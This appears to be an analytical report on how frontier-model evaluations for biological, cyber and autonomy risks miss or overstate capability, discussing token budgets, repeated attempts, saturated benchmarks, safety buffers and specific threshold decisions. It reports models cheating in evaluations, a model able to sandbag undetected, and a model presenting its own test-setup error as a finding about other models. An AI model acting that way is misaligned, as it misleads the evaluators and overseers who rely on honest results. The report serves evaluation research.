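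### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.1

These trials mainly test how much models help beginners. Anthropic's upper biological threshold, CB-2, concerns a well-resourced team that uses a model in place of a scarce specialist to develop a novel weapon. The threshold used to cover significant help, but the company has reworded it. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty and for mostly qualitative reasons, that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2. The model rarely produced new ideas, it misjudged strategy, and it made mistakes that only an expert would notice.

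Much of this evidence came from *red-teaming*, in which people try to use a model for harm so that its developer can see how far they get. Experts scored the help they received from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave a 4, but with so few experts this is weak evidence. If none of nine independent experts gives a 4, as many as 28% of all such experts could still do so, at 95% confidence. With three experts, the upper limit is 63%.

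Anthropic also ran a planning exercise in which five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, were asked to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams are too few to show whether specialists do better, because even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in ten.

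Later in September, outside reviewers assessed the public evidence and agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross the threshold, but they objected to how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. The decision relied heavily on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had also introduced no new automated test for this threshold since at least May 28. The reviewers expected that expert ratings would become impractical as models improve and the time for testing shrinks, and they considered this level of evaluation too shallow for more powerful models.

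The reviewers' most specific criticism concerned a task in which a model must analyse and design RNA sequences. Anthropic compares the results with those of 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, whose instructions were to spend no more than two to three hours. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times more resources, valuing the tokens at $50 and a researcher's time at $150 to $250 an hour. These prices alone give a ratio of 6 to 15, so the reviewers' lower range presumably allows for other costs, such as the processor.

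An extra $50 of computing might raise the score a lot or not at all, so cost is only a rough guide to elicitation. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the limit, show how the score changes with more computing, or justify the present limit. The limit matters because newer models generally gain more from large computing budgets, as the AI Security Institute found. But a higher score on the RNA task might not have changed the decision. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) that the model already passed the automated tests for this threshold, and that Anthropic did not consider that sufficient. He writes that these evaluations have drifted from formal tests towards "vibe checks", which work only if the people making the judgement act responsibly.

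The reviewers were most concerned about the lack of an independent assessment. Outside experts had helped to test Mythos 5.1 for biological risk, but Anthropic reported no outside judgement of its overall conclusion. For autonomy, by contrast, it had given outside organisations a near-final version to examine. The reviewers proposed that an assessor see all the unpublished data behind the biological decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They said SecureBio's review of a recent Risk Report, Anthropic's periodic report on the risks from all its models, describes how this could work.

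SecureBio has published rules for its model assessments that address several of these problems. It asks for model versions without safety filters, keeps some tasks secret to check for leaked answers, and says publicly when its access was inadequate. Developers can have confidential business information removed from its reports, but not unfavourable findings. An assessor following these rules could find errors in how Anthropic ran or interpreted its tests, but would still need more experts to make the ratings less noisy.

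### When high scores overstate the help

The trials by Hong and by Zhang used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. On computer tasks, novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate as those without. In the laboratory, the estimated gain was 1.4-fold, and the models may not have helped at all. A developer that expected the same gain in the laboratory as on computer tasks would have overestimated the help, since even the top of the laboratory trial's interval is 2.62-fold.

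Records from the laboratory trial suggest some reasons. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video better shows how to handle cells. In the DNA assembly task, models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Novices who used models submitted their first orders sooner, but those orders were no more likely to be right. Experts write most benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Even in tasks done on a computer, models working alone often outscored novices who had their help. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and assisted novices scored 25%.

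Some of this shortfall could disappear as people become better at using models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, and nobody could study the tasks outside the sessions. A determined attacker could upload images and study at any time. The models in the trial also date from the summer of 2025, more than a year behind the current frontier. Hands-on skill may also be less of a barrier than biologists assume, since over half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without AI. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models can already guide motivated users through developing biological weapons.

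For thresholds about help to novices, the evidence suggests that written tests prompt safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out such help. That summer, novices with access to Opus 4 and competing models completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet. But the trial could have missed a doubling of the success rate, so it does not prove that Anthropic added the safeguards before Opus 4 reached the threshold.

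Written tests probably overstate the danger less when the threshold concerns novel weapons. A well-resourced team already has people who can handle cells, recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Such a team could turn more of a model's knowledge into results than the novices did, and could draw out abilities that a handful of red-teamers missed. Anthropic's exercise with the five teams came closer to this situation than the novice trials did. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team had it, so there were no unaided results to check that against.

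## How much do cyber evaluations miss?

Cyber evaluations are much easier to repeat than biological ones because a computer can usually check whether a hacking attempt worked. Evaluators can run the same model hundreds of times with different tools and amounts of compute, and so measure how much capability a more limited test would have missed. In 2025 and 2026, they found that tests with little compute miss a lot of capability, and that many of the tests are too easy for the best models.

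### What the tests leave out

In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string, the flag. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, while a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. *CyScenarioBench*, from the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that a model that does well on single tasks often fails when it has to combine them. CTFs also give the model a clearer goal than a real attacker would have, and the model may have seen the solutions to public CTFs in training.

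Other tests use real software with flaws that researchers have already found. The model has to trigger the flaw or write a working attack. These tests are closer to a real attack, but they don't measure whether the model can find unknown flaws, which is part of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

A cyber range is a simulated network that a model attacks from start to finish. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends, and faces no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. Few ranges are open to outside researchers, so *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from networks of several machines.

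Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses current software and devices with no planted flaws. Some of its challenges require a model to find a flaw nobody knew about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model did this several times, including in a widely used database system.

Most of these tests measure what a model does alone, although a human attacker could choose its targets and correct its mistakes. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also describes one model exploiting progress another model had already made on the same target, which a test that starts every model on a fresh system would miss.

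Leaving out defenders makes a test overstate what a model could do to a well-protected company, while leaving out human help makes it understate what an attacker could do with the model. Only the understatement could make a rule-out wrong, because a model that fails against an undefended network would almost certainly fail against the same network with defenders.

### Computing budgets and tools

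Evaluators normally limit how many tokens a model can use on a task. These limits made little difference to older models, which soon got stuck anyway. AISI and Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) that newer models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

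Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, which could put it over a capability threshold. That is about five points per doubling, so another doubling would bring the rate to about 35%.

The ten models that McFadyen and colleagues found still improving on CTFs, from OpenAI's o3 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. The results on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens, were more mixed:

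| Model | Result | Still improving at the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | No complete solution | No, it had stalled at a low level |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | No complete solution; 16 of 32 steps on average | Yes |
| **Claude Mythos Preview, early version** | Complete in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Yes |
| **Claude Mythos Preview, later version** | Complete in 6 of 10 attempts | No, it had levelled off at a high level |

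A flat curve can therefore mean that a model is weak or that it has nearly finished the test, while a rising curve means that the score is only a lower bound. Testing a model before its training is complete can also miss capabilities. The later version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the early version never completed it.

AISI also measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with 80% reliability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates that the best models have a horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts them off first. For example, no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded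 a failure for every model, even the most capable.

The difference between two hours and 14 is about 2.8 doublings. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons measured with 2.5 million tokens were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a test with the small budget would show a 14-hour horizon about 13 months after a test with the large one. Recent models have improved faster than this trend. With a doubling time of three months, the delay would be about eight months, and either delay would use up a large safety buffer.

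The 14-hour figure is uncertain. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), in May the longest task in the set took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is longer than any task it tested. AISI also keeps the 2.5-million-token limit so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the results understate what models can do. It would therefore be risky for a developer to use such a score to rule out a dangerous capability.

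The gap also seems to be growing. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

Better tools can matter as much as more tokens. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on nine cyber ranges, the model made no meaningful progress on five of them without a specialised toolkit. On another range, it succeeded in two of five attempts with only basic tools. An evaluator who supplied only basic tools could therefore have concluded that the model was incapable of attacks it could make progress on with better tools.

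### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task in 5% of its attempts. A test with one attempt will miss this ability 95% of the time. Ten independent attempts will all fail with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An evaluator would need 59 attempts to bring the chance of a miss below 5%.

AISI often makes five attempts per task. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, all five would fail 77% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeds at least twice in five attempts, which excludes lucky successes. This rule is sensible for comparing generations of models, but as a warning it would miss a task with a 5% success rate 98% of the time, and one with a 30% success rate about half the time.

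A 5% success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so each success would cost about $200 at that rate. The cost could be much higher on a defended network, because one failed attempt might alert the defenders and lead them to fix the weakness.

The calculation applies to a single task, not to an average over many. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on OpenAI's published results, gives scores for a test in which models work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If each attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would have solved 96%. The model evidently solved some tasks easily and could hardly solve others at all, so extra attempts helped much less than they would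 have if every task were equally hard.

Evaluators must also decide whether to spend a fixed budget on one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options on TerminalBench rather than on cyber tasks, though both have models work step by step on a computer. Ten short attempts solved 72% of TerminalBench tasks, and one long attempt solved 66%. The short attempts did better only when the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens, and their advantage was smaller for newer models.

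None of this is very expensive. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 CTFs would cost about $3,600, and 59 attempts at each would cost about $42,000. Checking the results may be a bigger obstacle. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), every model tested sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder, a news site, reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI staff therefore read transcripts before publishing results. Making 59 attempts per task would produce over 4,000 transcripts, and at these rates several hundred would contain an attempt to cheat.

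### From a low score to a rule-out

A low score supports a rule-out only if several other claims are true. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out these claims for cyber. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The paper's template is for an "inability" argument, that a model could not do serious harm even without safeguards.

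The developer first identifies ways the model could cause harm and concentrates on the easiest, since a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. In the main example, a model gives a technical non-expert as much help finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer then chooses *proxy tasks*, which stand in for this ability and are safe to test. Here they are two sets of CTFs, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. The developer works out what an apprentice would score on them. If the model scores lower, and the testers have tried hard enough to draw out its abilities, the developer concludes that it can't give the non-expert that much help.

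Any step can produce a false negative. The developer may overlook an easier route to harm. New kinds of attack are especially hard to list in advance, so the template relies on monitoring for them after release. The proxy tasks may leave out something the model is good at, and staff under commercial pressure may prefer tasks it does badly on. The passing score may be too high if the people used to set it were more skilled than the apprentices they were meant to represent.

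Testers may also elicit too little of the model's ability. Goemans and colleagues match the required effort to the attacker, so a threat from amateurs calls for less elicitation than one from a government. But a government might train the model on a private collection of software flaws that the developer can't match. The template compensates with a more conservative threshold, which works like a safety buffer. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, was still hypothetical when the template came out in 2024. Two years later, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do it undetected.

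Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false but suggest that developers could assign probabilities instead. If a rule-out depended on four independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%. If any of them were false, the argument would no longer support the conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true.

### Current industry practice

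The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) finds that members' cyber thresholds mostly concern the ability to give significant help to people with little expertise and the ability to carry out whole attacks without human involvement. The members have not agreed on how much help is "significant" or what counts as state-of-the-art security in a target.

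The Forum recommends that developers base threshold decisions on several kinds of evidence, including CTFs, ranges, expert testing and trials with people. It advises looking for abilities that would remove a major obstacle for attackers, such as finding unknown flaws or moving through a network. But it acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of results shows that a model has crossed a threshold, so two developers could interpret the same results differently.

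Developers mostly use different tests. The Forum gives a partial list of nine public benchmarks that its members have cited. Seven of them are each cited by only one company. Three companies cite each of the other two, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, but SWE-bench Verified measures ordinary software engineering. Developers also give models different tools and prompts, which the Forum says makes their results hard to compare. Their frameworks mostly focus on low-skilled attackers, but the Forum points out that highly skilled, well-resourced groups may be able to do the most harm.

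### Which tests still work for the best models

A saturated test can still clear a weak model, since failing an easy test is good evidence of inability. It can't clear a model that passes. This now applies to several types of cyber test:

| Test type | Recent results | Separates the best models? | Can support a rule-out for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CTFs and other short tasks** | Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt | Barely | No |
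| **Known flaws, older tests** | GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench | No | No |
| **Known flaws, newer tests** | On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42%, GPT-5.6 Sol 30% and Claude Opus 5 22% | Yes | Only if the score is far lower than these |
| **Undefended ranges** | On CyScenarioBench, Astra averaged 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol 27% | Yes, for now | No, because the best models complete most scenarios at least once |
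| **Real systems** | On FrontierCyber, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol 34 | Yes | Possibly, for the hardest targets |

Mythos Preview solved AISI's longest tasks even with a small budget of 2.5 million tokens. It had also solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from Cybench, one of the two benchmarks that three companies cite. On Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect average in two of the three areas. In the third, evasion, it scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, so a test can fail to separate two models even when both score well below the maximum.

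Saturated benchmarks can hide large differences between models. Epoch AI reports that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to the maximum, which concealed how much better Mythos Preview was at writing attacks. Newer tests, including ExploitBench, revealed the difference. Astra has since saturated ExploitBench, but it scored only 39% on a version covering flaws from June to August 2026. The newer flaws may be harder, or contamination may have raised the older score. Either way, a perfect score on the older version is a poor guide to how well Astra handles unfamiliar flaws.

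FrontierCyber comes closest to testing the capability in OpenAI's Critical threshold, but its results are hard to interpret. Irregular grouped the challenges by expected difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. The categories evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for models, so failure on the Elite challenges doesn't show how far either model is from solving them.

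Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI also considered other evidence and, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), placed the model at the Critical level, which involves attacks on many hardened systems. Irregular and OpenAI may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's tests may have drawn out more of the model's ability. If OpenAI had relied on the Elite challenges alone, it could have ruled out a capability it later found.

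AISI is now adding active defenders to its ranges, because undefended ones will soon be too easy to separate the best models. But a model that fails against a defended network may still be able to take over an undefended one, so failure on the harder ranges could support ruling out only the ability to attack well-defended targets.

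## How much do autonomy evaluations miss?

Autonomy evaluations test how much software and research work a model can do without human help. Like the results of cyber tests, their results depend on the computing power and tools the model is given. The best models now pass most of the tasks in the standard suites, so a developer that wants to show a model hasn't reached a threshold needs other evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

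### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known suite, METR's, consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can mark. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses results in terms of how long tasks take humans. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. This measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can keep running. AISI also uses time horizons for cyber tasks.

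METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits a logistic curve of the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

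*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compares METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 with those of earlier models. GPT-5's horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies that k is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete one in ten 34-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

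The right success level depends on the threshold. A model must be reliable to replace a company's researchers, but it might do great harm through sabotage even if it succeeds only once in ten tries. AISI reports 80% time horizons, while METR's best-known figures are for 50%, so the two are not directly comparable.

A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As in the cyber tests, repeated attempts would therefore help much less than if the model had a 50% chance on every task.

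### What else changes the result

A time horizon describes a model together with its agent software. METR tries different software on a small set of practice tasks, fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability, and then runs the main suite. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. If so, the same token budget understates some models' ability more than others'.

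METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find runs in which the model cheated, and the reviewers can change the score. If METR missed all the cheating, and cheating raised the odds of a pass by 50% at every task length, GPT-5's measured horizon would rise from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours 45 minutes. Scoring every run with cheating as a failure can make the measured horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly.

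Time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. METR found that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Even within software, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If a developer set its alarm at a tenth of the threshold's task length, the buffer would cover little capability for a 30-minute threshold and a lot for a five-hour one.

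The human times are also uncertain, but METR treats each task's average time as exact and leaves out failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, so the rate of progress is better established than any model's horizon.

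The analysis can also introduce errors. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

The table below converts these changes into months of progress, assuming that horizons double every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives this rate for METR's November 2026 update.

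| Change in method | Effect on the horizon | Equivalent in months |
|---|---|---|
| **80% success instead of 50% (GPT-5)** | Divides it by 5.5 | 9 |
| **50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million (AISI's cyber tasks)** | Multiplies it by 7 | 10 |
| **Systematic error in human times** | Multiplies or divides it by 2.3 | 4 |
| **Including failed human attempts** | Raises it by 28% to 47% | 1 to 2 |
| **METR's correction of March 2026** | Lowers it by up to 20% | 1 |

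The first two changes are each larger than the six-month buffer in the invented example. If a policy set a threshold at "an eight-hour time horizon" without specifying the success level and the budget, the threshold's strictness could vary by more than a year depending on how those two were chosen.

### What happens when models pass almost everything

In January 2026, METR (2026) said that even its revised suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is so high because the suite has few very long tasks that a model could fail.

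Suppose a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week. The central estimate would put Opus 4.6 about six months of progress below it. But the interval includes 40 hours, so the developer could not rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that the model had already crossed it. A six-month buffer would not remove this uncertainty, because the whole interval spans 13 months of progress.

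A suite that every model passes produces few false negatives but, like a saturated cyber test, it can't show that the best models are below the threshold. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. On a good test, 98% of models above the threshold pass, as do 10% of those below it. If the model fails, the probability drops to about 2%, which is convincing evidence that it is below the threshold. Some years later, 98% of models above the threshold might still pass the same test, along with 95% of those below it. Almost every model then passes, and a pass raises the probability only from 50% to 51%.

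The test's sensitivity is 98% in both cases. If the developer still treats every pass as an alarm, its threshold becomes very strict. If staff dismiss the pass and decide by other means, the effective trigger level depends on their judgement, and the test's error rates no longer indicate how strict the threshold is.

Longer tasks can restore some of the test's value. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with a suite that includes much longer tasks. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so its task lengths are less certain.

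METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests are far from saturated, but on the evaluation design task, METR placed every model "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now places Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". There are too few such tasks to predict how quickly models will improve on them.

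### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its policy had a threshold, AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic had once used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as a benchmark for autonomy. By METR's central estimate, Opus 4.6 could already complete even longer tasks half the time. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests, so Anthropic based its decision about the threshold mainly on a survey of 16 staff who had used the model.

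Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a separate report on sabotage risk partly for that reason.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, addressed the wider danger that a model could automate research in important fields, including AI. It described Opus 4.6 as able to do long software tasks well but far from able to automate all the work in such research. It rated the risk "very low", the lowest rating among its four risk categories, but stated that Anthropic hoped to develop new methods as the current ones saturated.

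METR reviewed this part of the report in May, with access to some unpublished material, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

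The missing answer makes little statistical difference by itself. If all 16 people had answered "no", up to 17% of similar staff might still answer "yes", at 95% confidence. With 15 "no" answers, the limit is 18%, and if the sixteenth person would have said "yes", it rises to 26%. These limits account only for chance in who took part. The staff had all used the same model at the same company, so they could all have underestimated its ability if better tools would have revealed more.

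METR also objected that Anthropic's reasoning overlooked the possibility that models could speed up AI research substantially before they can automate it fully. Asking whether a model can replace a researcher would not detect such a speed-up.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field. This evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion but not its method. If the model had been above the threshold, evidence from three months of public use would have come too late to inform the decision to release it.

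The next Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, covered more capable models, including Model 2, which is for internal use only. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says models still had room to improve on one test of whether they can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Claude Mythos Preview 54.8% and the newer Claude Mythos 5 only 50.3%. On a general capability index, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress. The two measures therefore give quite different impressions of how close Model 2 is to doing a researcher's job.

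Anthropic had also become less confident about the risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions. Its argument implied that this risk was very low, but Anthropic rated it "low" because of increased uncertainty. In February it had rated the corresponding risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". Adjusting for uncertainty works somewhat like a safety buffer, though Anthropic did not base the adjustment on a measured error.

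### Tests on real work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it expects of its employees. The October 2026 round used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all their submissions.

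Automatic marking rarely catches some of the kinds of failure that occurred. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models' abilities. Models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work involving judgement.

Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two of them, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, lead Epoch's general capability index, so high scores on a suite can overstate how well a model does real work.

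Epoch's standard is demanding because a submission must meet every requirement. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each 90% of the time, it would complete the task only 35% of the time. At 97% per requirement, it would complete the task 74% of the time. A developer that waited for completed tasks before treating a model as a concern might therefore get little warning. Epoch has already removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try.

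Figures from inside the AI companies also suggest that test suites overstate models' ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% time horizons on staff's real work with estimates for the same models based on METR's scale. The METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, those gaps equal about a year and a half of progress. However, Naam extrapolated the METR-based figures from general capability scores, which adds error. METR also times people who are new to each project and need longer than employees who know the code, so part of the gap comes from measuring task length differently.

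Tests that require finished work can miss a danger that the thresholds cover. An assistant that makes mistakes can still speed up a researcher who knows which tasks to hand over and how to check the results. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November, according to which AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Anthropic's current threshold uses the same factor, applied to the pace of progress in AI capabilities rather than to the productivity of individual researchers. A model could fail all of Epoch's tasks and still contribute to such a speed-up.

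### How the errors compare across domains

| | What makes scores too low | What makes scores too high | What still separates the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | Refusals, short time limits, trials too small to detect real help | Written answers that a novice can't put into practice | Mostly expert judgement |
| **Cyber** | Small token budgets, basic tools, few attempts | Undefended targets, cheating | New flaws, complex ranges, real systems |
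| **Autonomy** | Small token budgets, no measure of partial speed-ups | Tidy tasks with automatic marking, cheating | Very long tasks, real work, staff judgement |

As with biological tests, the autonomy results that are easiest to collect tend to overstate practical ability, and the final decision often depends on a few people. The elicitation gap should be smaller for AI research because a developer's own staff use the models every day, but evidence from that use accumulates only after a model is in use inside the company.

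Evaluators can reduce many of the errors in cyber tests by giving models more tokens and more attempts. In autonomy tests, this helps only if the suite contains tasks the best models can fail. Such tasks are slow to write and time, because a human expert needs a full working week for each attempt at a 40-hour task.

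## How large are developers' safety buffers?

Anthropic and Google published figures for their safety buffers but have since dropped them. OpenAI's framework has none. The table lists the rules for when staff test a model and how far below a threshold the warning level is set.

| Policy | When staff test | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, September 2023** | After every 4x increase in effective compute, and every 3 months | 6x |
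| **Anthropic, October 2024** | After a 4x increase, or 6 months of better fine-tuning and elicitation | Model must be "sufficiently far" below |
| **Anthropic, July 2026** | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, plus analyses of significantly more capable models | Not stated |
| **Google, May 2024** | After every 6x increase, and every 3 months of fine-tuning | At least 6x, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
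| **Google, April 2026** | Before a new model's first external release, and after material changes | "Marginally earlier" than the critical level |
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | Before every release the framework covers | Not stated |

### The sixfold buffer of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* measured the buffer in effective compute. Anthropic aimed for a factor of six, so the warning would come when a model had a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold.

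Suppose a model reaches the threshold at 60 units of effective compute, which puts the alarm at 10. A model with slightly under 10 units doesn't set off the alarm. By the next test, after a fourfold increase, it has almost 40 units and can grow by a factor of only about 1.5 before it reaches the threshold.

That factor of 1.5 has to cover all the capability that the tests miss. Suppose a test draws out so little of a model's capability that the model performs like one with half its effective compute. A model with just under 20 units would then look as if it had just under 10, and wouldn't trigger the alarm. By the next test it would have almost 80 units, almost a third more than the threshold.

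This is the worst case, in which a model tests just below the alarm level. If effective compute grows at a steady rate and the alarm level is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests, the model will typically be at twice that level by the next test. In the example this is 20 units, which leaves a factor of three.

The remaining factor had to cover more than missed capability. Anthropic said it made the buffer larger than the test interval so that training could continue while staff ran the tests. It also relied on the buffer when testing half-trained models, which may score lower because they lack the final rounds of fine-tuning.

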